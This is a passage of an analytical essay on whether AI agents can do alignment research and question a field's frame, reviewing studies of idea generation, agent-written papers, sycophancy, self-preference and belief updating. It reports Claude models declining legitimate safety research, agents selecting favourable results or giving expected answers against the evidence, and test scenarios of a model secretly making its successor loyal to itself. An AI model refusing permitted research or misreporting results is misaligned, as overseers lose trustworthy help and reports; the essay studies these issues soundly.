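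The test on 2025 papers also shows a difficulty with searching for neglected ideas. To predict new combinations, a version of the system built from earlier data selected 10,000 of about 1.14 million sets of three ideas, and 2,424 sets appeared in 2025 papers. Of these, 1,411 were strictly novel, meaning that no earlier paper in the data had used all three ideas. A larger β gives more weight to U.

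| β | Sets found in 2025 papers | Strictly novel sets found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected by chance | 21.2 | 12.3 |

At β = 0.6, the system found only slightly more strictly novel sets than chance would predict. Artiles and colleagues generated their proposals at β = 0.7, so the test gives less support to the method as they use it. They reply that neglected ideas probably take more than a year to appear, which is reasonable. The test also doesn't quite match the goal, because people were already fairly close to any combination they published within a year.

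With β = 0.7, the 300 proposals amounted to 225.2 distinct ideas, more than either language model produced. Their quality is less certain. Ten people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning or computer science each rated one proposal from each source. The new method and Claude tied for overall quality at 4.03, but random combinations scored 3.75, slightly above Gemini's choices at 3.68. Claude wrote up all the proposals, including the random ones, and fluent writing may have made weak combinations look sensible.

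Artiles and colleagues had an automated system carry out ten proposals from each source on a small scale. This was the same system that had turned Claude's ideas towards interpretability. GPT-5.5 then compared the resulting reports without being told their sources. The new method's reports ranked highest on average and took three of the top five places. None of the method's ten proposals became an interpretability project.

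The judge seems to have been about as reliable as a human expert. It agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. But preferring one report to another doesn't show that its idea works at full scale or changes how anyone does research. Artiles and colleagues say a proper test would follow such ideas for years. Tiptree, a company two of them co-founded to sell research-discovery tools, funded the work, which is another reason to want independent tests.

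The system also cannot identify why researchers have neglected a combination. Perhaps nobody thought of it, or several people tried it and never published the failure. In some fields, people may have avoided it because it was dangerous. Artiles and colleagues raise this last possibility and recommend a safety review before anyone applies the method to research that could have harmful uses.

A more basic limitation on finding a new frame comes from the first step. Artiles and colleagues deliberately extracted methods from the papers, because methods are easier to recombine than results. The catalogue therefore contains techniques and ways of evaluating them, but not the papers' research questions or premises. The system can suggest an unexpected way to study language models, but it has no direct means of suggesting that researchers are studying the wrong thing.

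Someone could build a similar catalogue of questions and assumptions in alignment research and search it for promising directions that drop a common assumption. This might work for assumptions that at least some papers state and dispute. A premise that everyone shares is harder to find this way, because researchers seldom write down what they don't expect anyone to question.

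## Open-ended and conceptual research without a score

Besides having an idea, a researcher has to carry it out, notice when it is failing and decide what to try instead. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do all of this without a score to measure their progress.

They call their method a shadow evaluation. Researchers with an unpublished paper write down its central question without hinting at a promising approach. An agent works on the question and writes its own paper, which the researchers review as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot have memorized the findings and cannot look them up online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same problem.

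### Two questions from unpublished papers

The first question came from a paper on language model personas, whose authors include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. A persona is a stable pattern of behaviour that can affect how a model acts in situations its training did not cover. The agent had to find out whether researchers could split personas into separate traits and control each trait by changing the model's parameters. Its instructions described activation steering, the main rival method, as flawed.

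The second question was about models that make predictions from tables, such as medical or financial records. These models become less accurate when new records differ from the examples they were given, and people may not notice because the right answers often arrive late. The agent had to design an alarm that went off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm also had to depend on a feature specific to this type of model.

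For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for GPUs. It did nearly all the engineering by itself. It reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset a complete paper. Kirgis and colleagues fixed one software bug, extended the original deadline by a day and asked for a more readable final draft. Of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about the engineering, nine had expected the agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve.

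The original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The persona agent had picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a clear reason. It trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if nothing else about it has changed.

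The other agent tried several signals from inside the prediction model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He knew from his own work that these particular signals fail, so the experimental results were probably right, but they didn't justify a conclusion about all such signals.

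Both agents also settled on an approach very early. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Within fourteen hours, the other agent had considered and rejected six approaches, with about 110 hours left before its original deadline. Neither spent even half its budget for model use. A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, one of the persona paper's authors, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

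### Whether the agents questioned the question

Kirgis and colleagues relate this behaviour to a known weakness of language models, which often fail to question the premise of a request. They support the connection with indirect evidence, citing models' scores on trick questions and the models' failure to improve at a board game with practice.

In both runs, the agent reached a conclusion that contradicted part of its instructions. The persona agent compared changing the model's parameters with activation steering, giving both methods the same training budget, and found that its own method was no better. This removed much of the reason for asking the question. The other agent's instructions were based on the assumption that the prediction model's internals held something useful for an alarm, but the agent concluded that they did not.

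So the agents could contradict a premise, but they did not then look for a better question. The persona agent could have asked, for example, why two such different ways of changing a model's behaviour worked equally well. Instead, both agents wrote up the contradiction as a negative result. This may be partly because their instructions required a paper and did not allow them to give up. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they became locked into an early conclusion, and two runs are too few to settle which is right.

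Both sets of original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. This is a good sign for a research assistant but less encouraging for a newcomer who is supposed to bring different assumptions, though the authors presumably also had good reasons for starting there.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. This agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset in which the population had changed, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. Like them, it made no new contribution.

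The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. No person attempted the questions under the same limits. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research. The study is good evidence that these agents were poor at judging their own projects, but weak evidence about later models.

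### What happened when researchers asked about theory

Both of those questions could be studied with experiments, but other alignment research consists mostly of argument and mathematics. In "agent foundations", for example, researchers try to define basic concepts such as agency, goals and optimization clearly enough to reason about systems that do not exist yet. There are no controlled studies of how well models do this work, but several people have described trying models on it.

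Demski (2024), in *LLMs for Alignment Research*, compared using models for programming with using them for the mathematical philosophy he usually works on. Both involve turning an informal description into a formal one. Models wrote faulty code, but he could keep pointing out the faults until it worked. When he asked about alignment theory, he got "garbage". The responses agreed with whatever he said and summarized it, and any reasoning they added was usually wrong.

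He was mostly using versions of Claude from before Claude 3, and he found GPT-4 worse than Claude 2. These models are now very old, and even in 2024 he thought Claude 3 was somewhat better. He also said he might be a better alignment researcher than programmer, which would matter because models tend to help beginners more than experts.

Demski reported that whatever alignment problem he brought up, Claude tried to present Constitutional AI as the solution. This is Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, and Anthropic had used it to train Claude. Claude also defended the kind of experimental work Anthropic does against more theoretical approaches. According to Demski, Anthropic had only wanted the model to know some basic facts about itself. This is one person's impression of an old model, but it is a fairly clear example of a research assistant favouring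 one school's approach over the others.

A more recent account comes from *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026. The fullest reply came from a researcher whose colleague, David, tried about once a day to hand some of their theoretical work to a language model. The researcher wrote that the models were most useful as a better search engine, or "Google Search Plus Plus". They could find a relevant known result, and occasionally combine several into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new, they were "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. The researcher did not name the models.

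Someone later asked in the same discussion whether Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol were any different. One person testing both said they were definitely better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that it was too soon to judge them on new theory. The person who asked had noticed no significant difference, but admitted to having become lazy about testing. By then, models had greatly sped up the researchers' programming. The gap Demski noticed in 2024 therefore seems to have persisted through several generations of models, at least for a few people doing an unusual kind of work.

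An informal experiment was more encouraging. The builder of an automated research assistant gave it two papers, one about auctions for sponsored questions in chatbots and one about incomplete contracts and AI alignment, and suggested a topic that connected them. About half an hour later, without further help, the assistant had written four complete papers. The builder did not name the underlying model.

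One of the papers asks when a chatbot will steer a user towards a more profitable question. Its main result is that this happens when

0 < ΔV < wΔB

Here ΔV is the value the user loses when the system asks the profitable question instead of a more informative one, ΔB is the extra revenue, and w is how much the system cares about revenue. But a system that just maximizes the user's benefit plus w times the revenue will steer the user whenever wΔB is greater than ΔV, which is the same result. The formula follows in one line from the assumption that the system trades the user's interests for money, so it is less of a discovery than it looks. It may still be a convenient way to state the problem. The builder accepted that the papers had flaws and hoped that reviewers, human or artificial, could pick out the good ones.

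In these accounts, the people who found models least useful were experts judging ideas in their own area, while the most positive report came from someone impressed by how quickly the papers were produced and how complete they were. It would help if experts reviewed such papers without knowing who wrote them.

Some theorists do get useful help from AI. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) uses game theory to model people who work against their own future selves, and its author developed the mathematics with substantial AI assistance. The post builds on the author's earlier model, so it seems that a person had the basic idea and AI helped work it out.

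### Carlsmith on empirical and conceptual research

In an essay on how automating alignment research could fail, Joe Carlsmith explains why theory might be harder to hand over to AI. He distinguishes three kinds of work by how people check it. Tasks that aim to raise a number, such as the benchmark scores in Anthropic's studies of automated alignment researchers, are the easiest to check. Empirical alignment research is harder, but he thinks it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. For conceptual research, the main method of evaluation is that "humans think about it", which he considers comparatively weak.

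Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating research itself and evaluating the process that produced it. A scientist who can't follow every step of a colleague's argument may still trust it because she knows the colleague is careful and wants to get it right. People usually have less evidence of this kind about an AI system, which might have learned to produce whatever its graders approve of. They therefore have to rely more on the work itself, which is a problem if the work is an abstract argument they find hard to judge.

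Carlsmith points out that alignment researchers already disagree about which research is any good. If experienced researchers cannot agree on whether a paper is progress, training a model on their judgements will not produce a reliable judge.

Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* describes part of the difficulty. On the usual view, a scientific theory has to match observations and predict new ones, while a mathematical theorem only has to follow from its axioms. Altair thinks agent foundations is not really science or mathematics. Its theorems are supposed to be relevant to real systems, but the systems that matter most are not available to test. Others in the area disagree and say they are looking for a theory that makes testable predictions about current systems, which would make their work much easier to evaluate.

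Empirical and conceptual work also overlap. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could run as many experiments as their budgets allowed. Their worst mistakes were in deciding what was worth measuring and what the results showed, and no experiment would have corrected those. Empirical research may be easier to hand over to AI on the whole, but parts of it depend on the same kind of judgement as conceptual work.

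In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first and using it to help with the rest, an approach he calls a "one-two punch". Large numbers of automated researchers could test evaluation methods, including ways for people to supervise stronger systems and detect sabotage, before anyone relied on those methods to judge conceptual work.

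This seems sensible for finding errors. Researchers could hide errors in arguments and see whether a new review method finds them. It is much less obvious how they would test whether the method recognizes a good new frame, because they would need examples of good frames that reviewers did not already know, and in alignment nobody is sure which frames are good.

### The dispute over handing over conceptual work

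John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that the main obstacle is the ignorance of the people asking. He imagines a client who hires an expert in a subject the client doesn't understand. The expert may deliver something that looks right and hide its faults. The two may wrongly believe they understand each other. Even a well-meaning expert may give up on the client's confused instructions and guess wrongly at what the client wants. Someone who hands alignment research to an AI would be such a client, and probably a very ignorant one.

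*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarizes a related concern of Wentworth's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's as "garbage-in, garbage-out". The concern is that if people train a model to do research they cannot do themselves, it will repeat their mistaken ideas back to them. Judging research may be easier than producing it, but perhaps not by much. The post gives the example of Yudkowsky's debate with Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would become far more capable than people. Both made reasonable points, and in 2021 many readers could not tell who was right. An AI system could produce any number of reasonable points, and its readers would be no better able to judge them.

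Wentworth's argument is strongest where the result of delegated intellectual work would become apparent too late. An obvious objection is that people delegate such work all the time. Most office jobs depend on it, and it works because checking that something is right is often easier than doing it. A patient can find out whether surgery worked without being able to perform it. This objection is convincing where, as with surgery, the result eventually becomes apparent.

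People who cannot recognize a solution to alignment when an AI system offers it could not recognize one they had found themselves either, but their understanding can improve. Wentworth concludes that those who want to hand over alignment research should learn more about it first, because that makes them better clients. Demski similarly thinks that models should help researchers who already have their own approach to alignment, since a plan that consists only of using AI to speed up alignment research has nothing in particular to speed up.

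A more basic disagreement is whether alignment needs a new frame at all. Many fields advance mainly through small improvements that people can make separately and then combine. In machine learning, for example, the gains from better data, architectures and training methods mostly add up. If alignment is similar, a lot of careful work within the present frame could be very valuable, and it would matter little if assistants rarely questioned that frame. Sceptics reply that small improvements are productive only after someone has solved the central problem, and that today's techniques are unlikely to work on systems built very differently. Neither side seems able to prove the other wrong until such systems exist.

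The opposite hope is that models are unusually good at finding new directions, even if they are mediocre at following them up. They can draw on more fields than any person can, and some people report that models help them explore many more ideas than they would alone. These reports are hard to assess because exploring more ideas doesn't necessarily lead to better ones.

In the most impressive example, mathematicians developed a new method for studying primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, from a suggestion in GPT-5.4 Pro's output. The method uses Markov chains, a standard tool of probability theory. The mathematicians used it to prove two conjectures from 1966, and wrote that researchers seemed to have overlooked it since a 1935 paper by Erdős. Applying a familiar tool in an unfamiliar place is recombination, but it is also the kind of neglected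 direction that people hope to find in alignment. The mathematicians could tell that the suggestion was good because it led to proofs, but readers might have no comparable way to judge an equally good suggestion about the nature of agency.

### Recognizing a good new frame

Reviewers normally ask whether a paper answers a question the field cares about, uses measures the field trusts and compares its results with the right alternatives. A sound new frame may do badly by all these standards, because it implies that the field has been asking the wrong question or measuring the wrong thing. A plausible but mistaken frame would do badly for the same reasons, so reviewers who hold the old frame may find it hard to tell the two apart.

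The persona study gives a small example of how this could happen. The reviewer complained that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper", in a side comment that the reviewer did not think belonged in a formal review. The original authors had wanted to map a space of personas that people could search when training future models. Months of work on the question had made them better judges but also given them a firm idea of what a good answer would look like. The agent's paper was still flawed, since a circular measure is a fault in any frame. But if an agent had found a good reason to abandon their whole approach, the original authors might have struggled to assess it fairly.

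An example with made-up numbers shows why producing more ideas would not solve this. Suppose agents make 1,000 proposals to drop a basic assumption, and ten are sound. If reviewers accept half of the sound proposals and 5% of the others, they will accept five sound ones and about 50 unsound ones. Roughly one in eleven accepted proposals will be sound, which might be good enough if following one up takes little time. But if reviewers cannot tell the two kinds apart, only one in a hundred accepted proposals will be sound, however many the agents produce.

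AI reviewers might help with the reading, but it is not clear that they would do better than human reviewers. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later identified, but listed the most serious ones among many minor ones. Both papers in the study deserved rejection, so it cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good paper.

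Another approach is to measure whether a model has good judgement about research. In one informal test, researchers took four alignment papers, showed seven models only the main claim of each, and asked them to suggest up to 64 other experiments the paper should contain. Another model then counted how many of the paper's actual experiments they had suggested. Together, the models suggested all eight experiments from one paper but only two of the seven from another. Five of those seven concerned one training technique, and telling the models about the first of the five did little to help them suggest the others.

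The test drew criticism because its main chart marked some models as having memorized one of the papers. A commenter pointed out that one of these models, Claude Haiku 4.5, came out two months before the paper. The researchers had only asked the models whether they recognized the papers, and weak models had apparently said yes by mistake. When the researchers instead asked the models to name each paper's authors, none could name any for that paper. The commenter doubted that the models had memorized any of the four papers, and was more worried about the small number of papers and whether the researchers had got the models to perform at their best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 equalled or beat the much stronger Fable 5 on all four papers, which also makes it doubtful that the test measures research ability.

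Even a much better version of this test would reward models for thinking of the same experiments as the researchers. That is useful if the aim is an assistant that can anticipate reasonable objections. But a model with a better frame than the researchers' might propose quite different experiments and would then get a low score.

A new idea probably has a better chance if it comes with a result that people can check without accepting the frame behind it. The rejected persona paper contained such a result. Earlier research had found that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. The reviewer considered the finding significant, though only because it contradicted researchers' expectations. Someone who disagrees with a new frame can still notice a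 result like that and try to reproduce it, but one surprising result seldom shows what should replace the old frame.

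## What a model is committed to when it has no career

Of the four newcomer properties, having nothing to lose seems to fit an AI system most clearly. Researchers stay with a frame mainly because of their reputation, funding, students and the years they have already invested. A model has none of these in the ordinary sense, but other things may still tie it to a frame.

A model with no reputation of its own may still defer to other people's. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of AI peer review, found a bias towards prestigious institutions, and cites another audit that found the same bias in nine models reviewing machine-learning papers. Biases about authors' demographics were often small, perhaps because developers had trained against them, but the prestige bias showed no sign of such correction. In biomedicine, the reputations of star scientists kept outsiders away, and AI reviewers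 with this bias could do the same even though they have no reputation to protect. *Prestige over merit* did not have people review the same manuscripts, so the models may be no more biased than human reviewers.

A scientist who needs a grant has a reason to propose what the panel likes. A model doesn't apply for grants, but its post-training rewarded answers that graders liked, which may leave it with a habit of pleasing people. It also has no students whose careers depend on its approach, but developers use models to train and grade other models, so a preference could still pass from one generation to the next.

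A fresh copy of a model also has no years of work to discard. The nearest equivalent is probably pretraining, in which it is trained on far more of a field's work than any professor could read. Pretraining clearly affects what information the model has, but it is less clear that it affects how the model behaves.

### How text about AI shapes behaviour

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a language model on text about AI systems that behave badly makes the model behave badly. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of training text. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text from which a blocklist had removed most text about AI, about 9% of the total. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as made-up research papers, news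 articles and stories. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well, often after considering behaving badly.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals in the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from texts on AI safety. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 scenarios, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over.

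The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. For the last column, the researchers gave all four models the same post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Covered scenarios | Held-back scenarios | Covered scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
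| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Text about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and the effect carried over to the held-back scenarios. Much of it remained after post-training, which narrowed the gap between the model trained on this text and the one trained on ordinary text from about 36 points to 24. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about harmful requests, so a company's more extensive post-training might narrow the gap further.

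A model does not simply end up resembling the AI systems it has read about. After post-training, the model that had read more about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to suppress in post-training. But when they added such text only in a final billion tokens of training, the model chose the bad action 74% of the time before post-training and 43% afterwards.

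Guessing would give 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% are hard to interpret. A model that always picked the first answer would also score 50%, because the researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest position bias, so some of the difference between 45% and 31% may come from how the models handled the format. The scores of 9% and 74% are too far from chance to be explained this way, though each condition had only one training run.

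The study is good evidence that text about AI can shape how a model acts when someone casts it as an AI assistant. It does not test whether a model reasons within the field's frame, because the models chose between two ready-made actions and never had to propose a hypothesis or an experiment. The study also relies on that frame, since its scenarios and its idea of a right answer both come from the AI safety literature.

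A similar experiment could test frames directly by training matched models on papers from different schools of alignment research and comparing the projects they propose. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000, but models of that size are too weak to do research. Data added late in training had large effects, so adding the papers at the end of a stronger model's training might be enough.

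General stories about kind AI companions changed the models' choices much less than documents describing what an AI system does in a specific situation. If research habits work the same way, such an experiment might show that thousands of routine papers on measuring deception influence a model more than a few essays arguing that the field is measuring the wrong thing.

### Agreeing with the user

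Models often go along with their users, much as junior researchers often go along with whoever decides their future. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with a user's incorrect opinion 63.7% of the time on average, almost regardless of whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. Someone protecting a career would defer mainly to people with power over it, so the models' agreement looks more like a general habit. The effect on a field's frame may still be much the same, because most people who ask for help with alignment research probably already work within one.

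*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how agreement can damage research. If an assistant chooses examples to fit the user's hypothesis, each one looks like further support, and the user becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth.

*BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models go along with false statements in a task closer to research. It used a language model to turn theorems from advanced competitions into false but plausible versions, which an expert checked, and asked models to prove them. The worst response is to attempt the proof, and the best is to disprove the statement and reconstruct the original theorem. A mistaken frame is a harder case because it can seldom be disproved.

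The models agreed less automatically when they carried out a complete research project. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) data that 73 teams of social scientists had already used to study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the analysis 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt that described the agent as a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws.

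The assigned belief hardly changed the results. Both agents' average estimate of the effect went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Human teams averaged −0.013 if they held anti-immigration views and −0.001 if they were neutral. All these effects are tiny, and the human researchers held their own views rather than randomly assigned ones. Still, this is some evidence that an agent with no real stake in an answer can be less biased than a person with one.

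Alizadeh and colleagues also directly told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code went from supporting the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 neutral runs to supporting it in 18, although its estimates were about the same. Codex went only from 3 to 5. An obedient human assistant might have done what Claude Code did, but agents can run far more analyses. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that this makes it easier to report only the analysis that supports a preferred claim, and harder for anyone else to notice.

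### Preferring text that models wrote

Scientists can become attached to their own theories. The closest equivalent in a model may be a preference for text it generated, which would matter because researchers already use models to review papers and judge whether ideas are new.

Such a preference is hard to measure, because a strong model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may just be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticizes early studies for failing to separate bias from quality. The same problem could arise in peer review. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers give inflated ratings to weaker papers. If papers written with AI help were weaker on average, those reviewers would seem to favour AI when they were only being lenient toward weak papers.

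*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) tested whether models, acting as judges, favor their own writing by checking whether each model chose its own text more often than the other judges chose it. The paper found no detectable effect, but the models did share a general preference for model-written text.

If AI judges all prefer the same kind of text, that may be worse for a new frame than if each model prefers its own output. A developer could deal with self-preference by using another company's model as the judge, but that would not fix a shared preference. An unconventional proposal written by a person might then lose to a conventional one written by a model. This goes beyond the evidence, however, because models that prefer a way of writing do not necessarily prefer the ideas that usually come with it.

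### Keeping a hypothesis after contrary results

For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific areas. Some tasks required the agent to identify unknown ions in a solution or work out a hidden electrical circuit, while others only required it to carry out a standard procedure. The researchers examined the written reasoning from a sample of runs. In 68% of these, the agent gathered evidence at least once and did not use it. It revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26%, and in 71% it never updated a belief.

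These figures probably make the agents look worse than they were, since an agent following a standard procedure may have nothing to revise. But the agents also ignored evidence in 60% of the runs that depended on forming and testing hypotheses. The study did not compare them with human scientists, who also ignore plenty of results. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which are now well behind the best.

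*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) found a similar problem in agents that included one running Claude Sonnet 5. When the researchers withdrew the data behind a benchmark's expected answers, the agents often reported that the remaining data did not support an answer, then gave the expected one anyway. The benchmark still awarded the Claude agents 77% of its credit. The researchers also reversed the data to point to a different answer. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology, but most of the runs that kept the expected answer never mentioned a conflict. In these runs, the model's expectations seem to have counted for more than the evidence.

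Models may also choose tests that are unlikely to prove them wrong. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted a game that the psychologist Wason used in 1960. The player learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and tries other sets of three to find the rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fits. But the rule is any three increasing numbers, and trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake.

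The researchers divided the number of tests that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that fitted it. This ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72 across the eleven models, and models with higher ratios tended to find more of the rules. A test that fits the guess can expose a guess that is too broad, but most of the hidden rules in this game were broader than the obvious guesses.

None of this means that models are unable to change their minds correctly. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

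new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the hypothesis is true / probability of the result if it is false)

Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, and then gets a result that is eight times as likely if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds should fall to 1 to 2, or about 33%. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models break this rule when they answer without reasoning first, but modern reasoning models calculate the exact probabilities when the problem determines them, and remain consistent over ten or more results.

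So the failures in research may come mostly from habit. An agent in a laboratory has to notice that a result bears on its hypothesis before it can do the calculation, and it has to estimate the probabilities itself. Bayes' rule also only moves belief between hypotheses that someone has thought of. A perfectly rational agent in 1904 could have compared every version of the ether theory without considering relativity.

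### Whether a model is neutral about alignment research

Alignment research can change models like the one doing it, so a model might have a stake in the results that no human researcher has. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants in simulated work at an AI company. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, found no sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, for example when its purpose was to reduce models' autonomy. GPT-5 did not refuse in this way, and the older Claude Opus 4.1 declined much less often.

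Self-interest does not explain this very well. Overall, the models declined about as often when the research concerned a different model, though they might still have expected that model to replace them. The purpose of the research mattered much more. The models seem to have had views about which research was acceptable. These views differed between companies and between versions from one company, so they probably came from training.

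A researcher can easily notice an open refusal and use another model. A model that helped with everything but consistently steered people towards its developer's approach would be harder to notice. The steering could be unintentional. The early Claude models that kept recommending Anthropic's own training method may have learned more about it than about the alternatives. When a company's own model works on its alignment research, an objection to the company's approach would have to come from a system the company trained.

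### Whether these habits can change

An optimist could accept all of this and reply that a model's habits are easier to change than a professor's attachment to thirty years of published work. A developer can change the model's prompt in a minute and retrain it in weeks.

The number game provides decent evidence for this. Jhaveri and colleagues tested models with two instructions that had helped people. One was to take a property of the last example and test the opposite. The other was to look for two complementary rules at once. Among the six models that reasoned at length before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Among the five that did not, the first instruction helped slightly and the second made results slightly worse.

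The researchers then trained models on reasoning produced with the first instruction, so that they would behave that way without the instruction. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way also did better on a different puzzle, about which objects set off a machine. It also got better at correcting itself in mathematics, solving 60% of the problems from one competition when given up to five more attempts after a wrong answer, compared with 33% for the original model. The gains in mathematics for a 32-billion-parameter model were too small to distinguish from chance.

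The evidence from research tasks is mixed. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents that only planned their work never explicitly stated a belief and updated it. Agents did so when a protocol made them record each hypothesis, their confidence in it and the evidence behind every change. Ríos-García and colleagues are much more pessimistic. Of the variation in success that their analysis could explain, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% and the software around the model for only 1.5%. But they compared only two general-purpose setups, neither of which was a protocol for revising beliefs. The success of the protocol in the 2026 paper may also partly reflect better record-keeping, since an agent can write down a lower probability without changing what it does.

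Making an agent state in advance a rule for what would count as support may not be enough to prevent biased conclusions. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for favourable results, 18 of its 20 runs supported the hypothesis. Eight of the 20 plans stated such a rule, so at least six of those runs must have supported the hypothesis, as did at least ten of the 12 without a rule. Someone independent may have to set the rule and apply it.

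Researchers have done less to reduce self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes how little earlier work there was and makes a first attempt by looking at the style of answers and the data used in post-training.

The pretraining study gives the best evidence that training can change a deeper tendency. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI only in the final billion tokens, the share of bad choices fell from 45% to 1%. After post-training, the share was 9%, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The added documents made up half of those final tokens, or about a thousandth of all the text the model was trained on.

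In all these cases, someone had already identified the fault and could measure it. To weaken a model's reliance on a frame, a developer would first have to know which assumption was suspect. Training the model to disagree more often would not help, because the model would reject good assumptions as readily as bad ones.

Commitments that are easy to change also have a disadvantage. The dissenters who kept working on the bacterial explanation of ulcers had to be stubborn for about thirty years. A model that gave up an idea whenever a user objected, or whenever its developer released a new version, could not have pursued that hypothesis for that long.
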